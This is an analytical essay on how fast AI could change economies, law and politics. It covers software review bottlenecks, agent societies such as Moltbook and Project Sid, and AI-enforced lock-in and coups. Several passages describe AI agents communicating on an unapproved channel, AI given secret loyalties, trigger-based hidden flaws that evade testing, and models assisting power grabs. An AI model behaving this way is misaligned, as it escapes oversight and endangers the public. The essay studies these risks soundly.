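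Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which takes time because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign them around many small motors instead of one central steam engine. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine and driving, firms have to show that AI is safe on a small scale before they use it more widely, and even a cleverer model would need time to build that safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

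Alexander thinks AI could speed up its own adoption. A company that wanted computers had to hire specialists and buy new software, but a capable enough AI could connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. He considers regulation the best reason to expect a long delay, though he notes that it held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. But if technology advanced ten times as fast, a five-year delay would span fifty years of progress at the current rate.

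AI could speed up government too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could check arguments, forecast the effects of policies and negotiate treaties. An AI negotiator could learn both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the terms. This help would shorten the preparation for a decision, but people would still have to be persuaded. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months, which is impressive for a short talk but left most of the confidence in place.

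### What has sped up so far

Software is the best place to look for early evidence, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most other workers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that it accepted.

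*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average number of proposed changes rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the baseline. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. After accounting for changes that affected everyone, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

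The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mostly by automating the checks. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

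This is good evidence against treating human bottlenecks as fixed. Within months, the company had greatly eased one of its own, mainly by asking less of its human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so there was no obvious drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. A parliament could keep up with technology in a similar way, by having fewer members read each law before it passes.

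The trend across the industry is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the study weights the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers the study calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

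Faster coding has so far led to much smaller gains in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

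| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers working at 1.3 times the old rate release in about nine months what used to take them a year. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps aren't much good, or users need time to find them.

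In their model of software production, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. In a simplified version with a single stage, output is

Q = (a·X⁻³ + (1 − a)·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that AI helps to produce, H is the human effort of checking and releasing it, and a is the weight on code. The exponents come from their estimate of how easily one can replace the other. If a is one half, which is only an illustration, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by 26%.

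If all research worked like this, MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten-million-fold rise in effort would achieve very little. But the limit holds only while human effort stays the same and AI can't replace it. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time checking it, and AI had already taken over much of the checking at a company studied by He and colleagues. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software.

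A speed-up in AI research would probably appear first inside AI companies. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. That September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. Both statements could be true, since progress can be fast without AI being the main cause, but they show how much a finding of dramatic acceleration depends on a company's own judgement.

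### Laws and model releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a day to say hello. Anthropic backed AI laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The table shows how long these laws and the EU's AI Act took.

| Law | Proposed | Takes effect | Time taken |
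|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 (many duties start later) | 40 months |

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, give a sense of how quickly AI models are released by comparison. It published the card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, followed by those for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. That is one every two to four months, not counting the company's other models. At this pace, about four releases fit into the time California took, and about eight into the time New York took.

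This comparison makes the law look further behind than it is. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, so not every release advanced the state of the art. A law that requires companies to disclose their safety tests also covers models that nobody had built when legislators wrote it. More specific laws go out of date faster. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add them partway through the legislative process.

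Legislatures can act much faster when they agree there is an emergency. In March 2020 the British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on a Thursday, and it was law by the following Wednesday. But such speed leaves little time for scrutiny, and Amodei himself thinks it is usually good that governments don't use their powers too hastily. He also argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how AI's dangers would appear, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks.

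Whether a year or two is too slow depends on how quickly a danger grows. If a danger grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort, the condition for a delayed regulator would require a response within about four months. All three laws in the table would be too slow, but an agency that already had the power to act might not be. Amodei proposes something close to such an agency, in which independent testers would check the most powerful models for four kinds of danger and the government could block the release of any that failed.

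### Limiting the speed itself

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Like the compulsory delays that some people want on stock markets, this would slow the fast process instead of speeding up its regulators.

The plan has three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach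 critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

Only the evaluators were easy to agree on. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed to them at once and OpenAI promised to do the same. A speed limit is harder to agree on, because any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Romero also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing before Anthropic's public share offering.

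Amodei returned to the subject in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists five, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

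MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the period of fastest change, but one of their suggestions is to speed up progress in AI software now. They argue that this could make the later explosion gentler by spreading the same progress over more years, because less room for improvement would be left when AI took over the research. However, the explosion would begin sooner, when governments had prepared less. A gentler peak might still be worth the earlier start for a legislature that needs a year or two to pass a law, but only if the legislature used the early years to pass the laws it needed.

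A speed limit could be useful even if technology still moved faster than politics. If it halved a tenfold speed-up, a president's four-year term would span 20 years' worth of new technology instead of 40. It would have less effect on models that companies had already released, which would continue to spread through the economy. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but California and New York each took about that long to bring a single law into effect, so legislators would have to know what they wanted before the slowdown began.

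## Conventions and rules in groups of AI agents

Researchers have put AI agents together in groups, from a few dozen in a game to more than 100,000 on a website, and recorded what they did. These records are the closest thing to direct evidence on how quickly machines form and drop social rules. Constitutions, wars and bacteria offer only indirect evidence of how AI agents would govern themselves. However, the agents were far from superintelligent, and the records cover minutes or weeks, not years.

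### A shared letter within fifteen rounds

A convention is an arbitrary habit that works because everyone shares it, like driving on the left. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models form conventions without being told to. They used a naming game, which Baronchelli and other researchers had already tried on people. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each choose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise they lose 50. Each agent can see the results of its own last five turns. Its instructions describe a game between two players and never mention a group, so no agent is trying to get the whole group to agree.

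At first, few pairs match. But an agent that has just matched nearly always repeats its letter, while one that has just failed usually switches. A letter with a small lead therefore gains more users. With three of the four models, groups shared a single letter by round 15. Groups running the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Ashery and colleagues report rounds, not clock times, but the time can be roughly estimated. Suppose each agent takes one turn per round and answers in half a second, about the usual delay before a chat model starts to reply. Fifteen rounds would then take under eight seconds if all the pairs played at once, or a minute and a half if they played one after another. If people needed as many rounds and took ten seconds per turn, they would finish in two and a half minutes with all the pairs playing at once.

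Faster agents would shorten this time in direct proportion, as the strong claim requires, because the game consists entirely of choosing, which makes p in Amdahl's law 1. Few political arrangements consist only of choosing. Agreeing on a letter is also easy because both players gain from a match and lose nothing by giving up their own letter. A tax or a property right is harder to maintain, since somebody can gain by evading or violating it.

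The groups did not choose letters evenly. When they could use the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which single agents already preferred. But a group could also have a strong preference that its members lacked. When the only choices were Q and M, Ashery and colleagues found that new agents running Llama 3 chose M 48.7% of the time, yet all 40 groups ended up with M. The preference comes from how agents react to their first few results. With Llama 3.1, the share choosing M rose from 50.8% on the first turn to 56.3% by the third, and the groups then amplified that lead until everyone used M.

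A developer who tested agents one at a time would miss this bias. The bias could also make a society's history repeat itself. For example, if a society of Llama 3 agents collapsed and started again from nothing, it would probably adopt M again.

### How small a minority can overturn it

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it normally kept it for the rest of the experiment. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose groups switched from Q to M without outside influence. To see what would overturn a convention, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how large this minority had to be.

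| Model | Share needed to overturn the favoured letter | Share needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |

A similar experiment with people supports a threshold of about 25%. Results differ widely between models, but the models were also tested under different conditions. The 2% figure comes from three runs with a single committed agent in a group of 48. The Llama 3 agents in this test also remembered only three turns instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert.

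For the other three models, a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 rounds, or 15 seconds at half a second per round. Such minorities would be easy to create by copying agents. If the threshold is the same in larger groups, someone could reach it in a society of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents by adding about 260 committed copies.

So a convention among AI agents can fall about as quickly as it forms. But the experiment doesn't show how often conventions would fall, because the experimenters decided when to introduce the committed minority. Without one, a group's favoured letter seemed very unlikely to change, however many rounds went by. In a real society, the rate at which conventions fall would depend on how often committed groups appear and what they want, and these might not follow subjective time at all.

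### Taxes and votes in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes an earlier simulation in which agents had more of a society to manage. Groups of them lived in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things. The agents ran on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's newest models.

In one test, 30 agents with identical personalities shared a village for 20 minutes. They reconsidered their goals every five to ten seconds and soon divided into farmers, miners, guards and other roles, which most of them kept. The designers had encouraged this by telling each agent what the others were doing and instructing it to keep its current goal until it had achieved it. But those instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents without the software for modelling other agents' intentions did not settle into lasting roles.

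In another test, a constitution required 25 agents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest every two minutes. Halfway through the 20-minute run, they received a new version of the law based on their complaints and votes. One group with three anti-tax campaigners cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, and its average payment fell from about 20% to 9%. When the designers collected complaints but kept the constitution fixed, payments stayed the same, so the agents were responding to the law itself and not just to the campaign.

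The reform took five minutes, from the first complaints to the new constitution, because the designers had fixed the time of every step in advance. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months from proposal to taking effect, about 190,000 times as long, but we can't infer from this how fast agents can reform a tax. The designers had also written the original law and the voting procedure, and had supplied an election manager to draft the amendments. Even the lower rate came from them, since a campaigner's instructions gave 5 to 10% as the right level. The agents gave their opinions, voted and obeyed the rules.

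That obedience was voluntary. The designers left out police because enforcement would have been too complicated to build, so an agent that kept its possessions faced no penalty. In several runs, an agent working as a guard did choose to watch over the chests.

Altera also released 20 missionaries for a joke religion, Pastafarianism, into a world of 500 agents. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. However, Altera counted an agent as a convert once it had used certain words, such as "Spaghetti Monster", and never removed it from the count. The result therefore shows that a religion can spread among agents within hours, but not whether they would keep it.

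*Project Sid* acknowledges a more general limit. Because the underlying models were trained on human writing, the agents' behaviour couldn't show how democracy or money would arise among agents with no prior knowledge of them.

### A website for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, invented a secret language and published manifestos against humanity. This would be striking evidence of fast cultural change if the agents had done it by themselves.

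People had a large part in it, however. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that people could post directly as any agent. Li also tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, so an agent should post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner keeps stepping in. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

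Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and 30% fell in between. None of the six most famous themes started with a clearly autonomous agent. One of them, agents' talk of "my human", came from the site's instructions.

The 55% is a rough figure at best, because irregular timing can have other causes. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of the study, and found that 99 acted irregularly. Many acted in bursts, with less than a second between actions, which suggests a script rather than a person typing. A person may have written the script, but that is a different kind of influence from dictating each post.

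Li's main check on the method is also unclear. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours around 1 February, and every agent then needed new login details. Li says that human-operated accounts came back first, which would support the method, but elsewhere says that the regular, automatic accounts did. The evidence that people could and did post as agents is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

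The shutdown is more useful for measuring how long the themes lasted. The table compares their share of posts before and after the shutdown, in data that cover two weeks in total.

| Theme | Before the shutdown | After the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Manifestos against humanity | 0.43% | 0.06% |

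Most of these themes lost more than half their share within days. Li attributes much of the decline to the absence of human prompting, but topics on human websites also fade within days, and the mix of agents changed at the same time. A theme is also weaker than a norm, and none of these studies gives an average lifetime for norms on Moltbook.

### Rules that came from the company

Zerhoudi and colleagues followed Moltbook for 40 days, collecting 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. By default, an agent checked the site every half-hour, so it could have visited 1,920 times in that period. A person who visits a forum once a day would take more than five years to make that many visits.

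The agents built very little in this time. In 91% of the discussions that attracted comments, the agent that started the discussion never commented in it. Only about 3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. Most agents also soon went silent. Among those that had posted or commented at least five times, 93% had been silent for more than two days when the study ended. Some may have come back later, but a society that loses members at close to this rate has few who could remember its customs.

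Behaviour did change quickly when the company changed its instructions. On each visit, an agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it, so a new rule could reach every active agent within about half an hour. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the instructions in 40 days. Strict limits took effect at once, and a redesign of the checklist in early March halved the number of posts per day. The agents ignored general advice, such as to vote for good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. The nearest thing Moltbook had to a constitution was a text file that its human owners could rewrite whenever they liked. The pace of its politics was limited by how often the owners chose to edit that file, even though the agents could respond in minutes.

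*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over one month, reports that communities settled on their own norms and that agents objected when others broke them. It also found that agents posted more after receiving many votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found nearly the opposite, with agents ignoring feedback and hardly adapting to one another. It also found that no agent stayed influential for long and that the community had no shared memory of which ones had been influential.

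The two studies measured different things, so both may be partly right. For example, an agent could post more often after a success without changing what it writes about. An objection also does little to enforce a rule if the offender never returns to read it. According to *MoltNet*, agents in a quarrel usually withdrew instead of escalating it, which avoids fights but leaves the rule-breaker unpunished.

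### Enforcement, succession and property

None of these studies shows a durable institution in which agents punish rule-breakers, pass offices to successors or protect one another's property. Moltbook's agents posted more than 12,000 cryptocurrency addresses, about 3,500 of which had been used in real transactions. But posting an address does not show that an agent controls the money, and other agents did nothing to secure it.

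This is weak evidence that AI agents can't build institutions, because Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory between visits and nothing to gain from staying, and the villagers in Minecraft had only 20 minutes. More capable agents can organise on a larger scale without permission. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents in a July test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a channel nobody had approved. It is still unknown how long such arrangements would last or who would inherit them.

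### An experiment on speed and upheaval

Researchers could test directly whether upheavals become more frequent as agents interact faster. They would need a simulated society with something worth fighting over, such as farmland that yields a harvest at fixed times. Agents would need long memories and the ability to own things, make rules, and seize the goods of those who break them. Some would have to retire and leave their offices and property to newcomers. The researchers would supply no laws or leaders and would not change the instructions once the run began. They would also define an upheaval in advance, for example as any change in who controls most of the land that breaks the society's own rules.

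Let v be the number of turns each agent takes per hour, and w the number of harvests per hour. Doubling both is like playing a recording at twice the speed, so the number of upheavals per hour must double as well. The simplest formula with this property is

λ = c · vᵃ · w¹⁻ᵃ

where λ is the number of upheavals per hour and c is a constant. If a = 1, upheavals keep pace with the agents' own time, as the strong claim says. If a = 0, they keep pace with the harvests, and faster agents merely have longer to talk between them.

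To measure a, the experiment would keep the harvests fixed and vary the number of turns between them. The designers could do this without faster hardware by pausing the simulated world while the agents take extra turns. They should use the same models at every speed, since a faster but weaker model would mix the effect of speed with the effect of ability. They should also mix several models within each society, because the naming game suggests that copies of one model may share a bias that appears only in groups.

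If agents took 100 times as many turns per harvest, upheavals would become 100 times as frequent at a = 1, 10 times at a = 0.5 and 1.6 times at a = 0.1. Researchers could usually tell even a = 0.1 from zero with about 60 upheavals in the slow societies and 95 over the same number of harvests in the fast ones. They would need more if upheavals came in waves, as they have among people, but they could keep running new societies until they had enough, whereas Clauset had only the 95 wars that states had fought.

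A second version could include a few slow agents, representing human owners, that start with most of the land and take one turn for every 100 that the others take. The researchers could record how many harvests pass before the slow agents lose their property. They could also test whether the slow agents keep it longer when fast agents act on their behalf.

The value of a would probably depend on what the agents own, since disputes over contracts can arise faster than disputes over land. The researchers should run the experiment with both a farming economy and a contract economy, because a value from the farming game alone would be a poor guide to digital minds that mostly trade promises.

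## Institutions that stop changing

Advanced AI might end social and political upheavals rather than make them more frequent. A constitution, treaty or dictatorship could reach lock-in, meaning that it could last for a very long time with little chance of being overturned. People would then be spared hundreds of revolutions in a lifetime, but they might have to live permanently with the result of the last one.

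Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of lock-in in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the series' weakest points and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A year later, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made a much more detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

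### Why regimes have fallen

Finnveden and colleagues review the factors that have overturned or changed governments, or could, and argue that AI could counter each one.

| Cause of change | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Minds that don't age and exist in many copies |
| Drifting values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Stored goals, with regular checks for drift |
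| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one succeed | Loyal AI soldiers, police and officials |
| Conquest | The Spanish and their native allies defeated the Aztecs | One dominant power or a world government |
| Natural disaster | Dust from an asteroid blots out the sun | Copies around the world and energy that doesn't depend on sunlight |

Ending death would probably matter less than it seems. Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both may be right, since a regime can outlive its leader and still change direction, as China did after Mao.

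Preventing rebellion would matter much more, because coups have been the most common cause of regime breakdown. A ruler today needs soldiers, police and tax collectors, and any of them may stop obeying. If loyal AI systems did all this work, a strike or mutiny by humans could not bring the government down. Outsiders could still attack it, but the government would have the resources to watch them.

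In 2022, hardware about as powerful as a human brain cost some $10 an hour to rent. At that price, assigning one AI watcher to each person, day and night, would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would reduce that to 7% of output, and Finnveden and colleagues cite past falls of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They doubt that a dominant institution would have to watch everyone this closely. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI as already dramatically reducing the money and labour that mass surveillance takes.

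### Keeping a goal unchanged

A written constitution doesn't specify how it applies to situations its drafters never imagined. An AI could store a much fuller record of what the drafters wanted and use it to judge new cases.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, put that AI in charge of all military and police AIs, and store copies in several places. The working AIs would keep learning, so their goals might shift, and the government would regularly start up the original AI to check them. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

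Finnveden and colleagues suggest further safeguards. An institution could often reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested earlier state. It could test copies in simulated crises and read their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. For important decisions, it could ask many copies and follow the majority.

The value of a majority vote follows from simple arithmetic. If each of n copies is corrupted independently with probability p between one check and the next, the chance that a majority is corrupted is

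P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With p = 0.001, a majority of three fails about 3 times in a million checks, and a majority of seven about 3.5 times in 100 billion. The table assumes one check a day, after which the institution restores any corrupted copy. Without those repairs, half the copies would be corrupt in less than two years.

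| Copies | Average time to failure if all corruption is independent | If 1% of corruption hits every copy at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 900 years | 210 years |
| 7 | 78 million years | 274 years |
| 11 | 6 trillion years | 274 years |

The middle column shows that a digital institution can offset the risk of running faster by keeping more copies. At s = 1,000, with one check per subjective day, all the times in the table become a thousand times shorter in calendar years. But going from seven copies to eleven makes failure about 76,000 times rarer.

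The results in the last column are much less encouraging, because adding copies hardly helps once they share even a few of their flaws. At s = 1,000, the 274 years shrink to 100 calendar days. For the institution to last a million years with daily checks at human speed, no more than about one corruption in 365,000 could hit all the copies together.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger interference, such as a meteor hitting a computer. Storing copies far apart protects against meteors, but not against flaws that all the copies got from the same training or an argument that would persuade any of them. Copies of one model can even share a bias that tests of single agents miss, as copies of Llama 3 did in the naming game.

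An institution could make shared errors less likely by giving its AI copies the same evidence in different orders, or by having copies that know less supervise those that know more. If some argument kept corrupting its AIs, it could train a simpler system to recognise and block it. These measures should help, but their effect would be hard to measure, because copies that share a flaw agree with one another, which hides the flaw.

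### Turmoil first, permanence afterwards

Like Bostrom and Shulman, Finnveden and colleagues think fast minds could cause so much turmoil that people would need a far more stable society just to be safe for a lifetime. Rulers might create one by enforcing treaties centrally and constantly checking government AIs. Much of the effort is the same however long the stability lasts, so rulers who had secured 50 years of safety might be able to add thousands more with fairly little extra effort.

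On this view, rapid change and permanence are successive stages of the same process. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

Suppose, as a simple model of the two stages, that each subjective year has a 1% chance of an upheaval and a 0.1% chance of a permanent settlement. On average, there will be ten upheavals before the settlement, whatever the value of s. Speed affects only the wait for the settlement, which averages 1,000 calendar years at s = 1 and one calendar year at s = 1,000.

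The chance that the settlement comes before any upheaval is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. At s = 1,000, the chance of 50 calendar years without an upheaval is almost exactly the same, but it would be practically zero if no settlement were possible. For either chance to reach 90%, a settlement would have to be nine times as likely as an upheaval in every subjective year.

But settlement may not speed up as much as upheaval does. A government can't rely on robot soldiers until factories have built them. If that delay kept the average wait for settlement at five calendar years, then at s = 1,000 people would go through 50 upheavals before it came.

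Rulers could start with temporary control and extend it until it is permanent. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on the risk of losing power at each stage. At s = 1,000, if the years are subjective, the first stage lasts less than four days and 13 stages cover 50 calendar years. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage has a 25% chance of surviving all 13, and will fall eventually. If its risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, it has an 81% chance, which barely drops even if the stages go on forever.

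MacAskill thinks the process may already have started. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into the institutions that AI enforces, the people who wrote the US Constitution will have shaped the distant future. He also expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

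### Seizing power with AI

The first permanent regime might come from a coup instead of a treaty. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes three ways someone could take control of a country's military AI. A head of state could have it trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the next generation of AI they help build. A hacker with a large technical lead could take over many weapons at once.

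These plots would need far fewer people than past ones. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and organisers of large undertakings have always had to persuade their workers that the work was at least acceptable. A small group with AI workers could skip that step. Automation would therefore remove both an important check on coups and a later threat to the rulers who took power.

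Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said that gradual changes, such as rising inequality and people's declining ability to understand events, may matter as much as deliberate plots. 80,000 Hours adds that elections might continue but have little influence because they come too rarely relative to the pace of change.

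Those who take power may not keep it. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes only severe disempowerment that lasts, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls human disempowerment permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of recovering their influence. Past coups have usually made countries less stable, roughly doubling the risk that a country replaces its constitution. To stay in power, a ruler who gained it by hacking an army would have to make sure that nobody could hack the army again.

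Current AI models offer only limited resistance to such plans. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests for help taking power from someone else. The models refused 13.8% of the time when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

Many of the requests were harmless, such as those set in fiction or an ordinary workplace, so the ideal refusal rate would be below 100%. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and named no illegal methods in the requests. Still, average refusal of power-related requests ranged from about 1% to 35% between models, so a user refused by one model can try another. A government that trained its own models could remove the refusals altogether.

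### Rivals, hidden flaws and old instructions

Most of the argument assumes that one institution dominates the world. If several powers compete, each has to worry that staying stable will make it fall behind. Constant testing and resets take resources, and an institution that avoids new ideas for fear of drift will miss useful ones. Suppose these precautions slow a country's growth by a tenth. By the time a less careful rival has doubled its economy ten times, the careful country has doubled only nine times and is half the rival's size. Finnveden and colleagues can ignore this problem because their dominant institution could forbid any AI that threatened to overtake its own.

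MacAskill describes two ways that several powers could all become permanent. They could train all their military AIs to obey a treaty and let each other inspect the results, which would also keep the winner of a race from breaking its promises. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that no power could take another's territory. He thinks this plausible between star systems, but on Earth every period when defence had the advantage has ended, as when attackers learned to overcome castles and trenches. Cyberattacks could also threaten a single world government. Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain about this threat, because one successful hack might do more damage where power is centralised.

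The plan also needs AIs that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because the AIs need not be smarter than humans or as efficient as their rivals. Even then, testing could miss some flaws. An AI could behave perfectly until it was given the factors of a certain enormous number. It could check the factors instantly, but its testers couldn't compute them and so could never trigger the bad behaviour. They would have to find the flaw by examining the AI's internal computations, or supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared.

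If people fail to align AI at all, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned systems to take over, rather than ordinary politics to return. Their paper does not discuss whether those systems could build stable institutions. If the AIs couldn't control their successors' goals, upheavals might continue with humans no longer in charge.

Even a perfectly preserved goal needs interpretation. MacAskill's two ghosts, Madison and Hamilton, would soon have disagreed. In early 1791, less than four years after both men had helped to write the American constitution, Madison told Congress that it didn't allow the national bank Hamilton had proposed. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating a similar bank. An institution that stored his mind would have had to choose between his views of 1791 and 1816, and decide whether he had drifted or learned something.

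Finnveden and colleagues would start up many copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differed, the institution could choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best. A very cautious institution could prevent hard cases from arising by stopping philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because even a stagnant society could achieve it. Stability of this kind would be much worse for people, and the institution would need enough power to stop everyone else's progress too.

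### A settlement made in haste

If the powers of 1800 had made their laws permanent, slavery would still be legal in much of the world and hardly any women could vote. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, imagines AI systems that still enforce the values of 2026 after people have changed their minds. Human leaders often replace a constitution that is too hard to amend. An AI that enforced the constitution would stop them from replacing it, so a bad rule could survive with no legal or illegal way to remove it.

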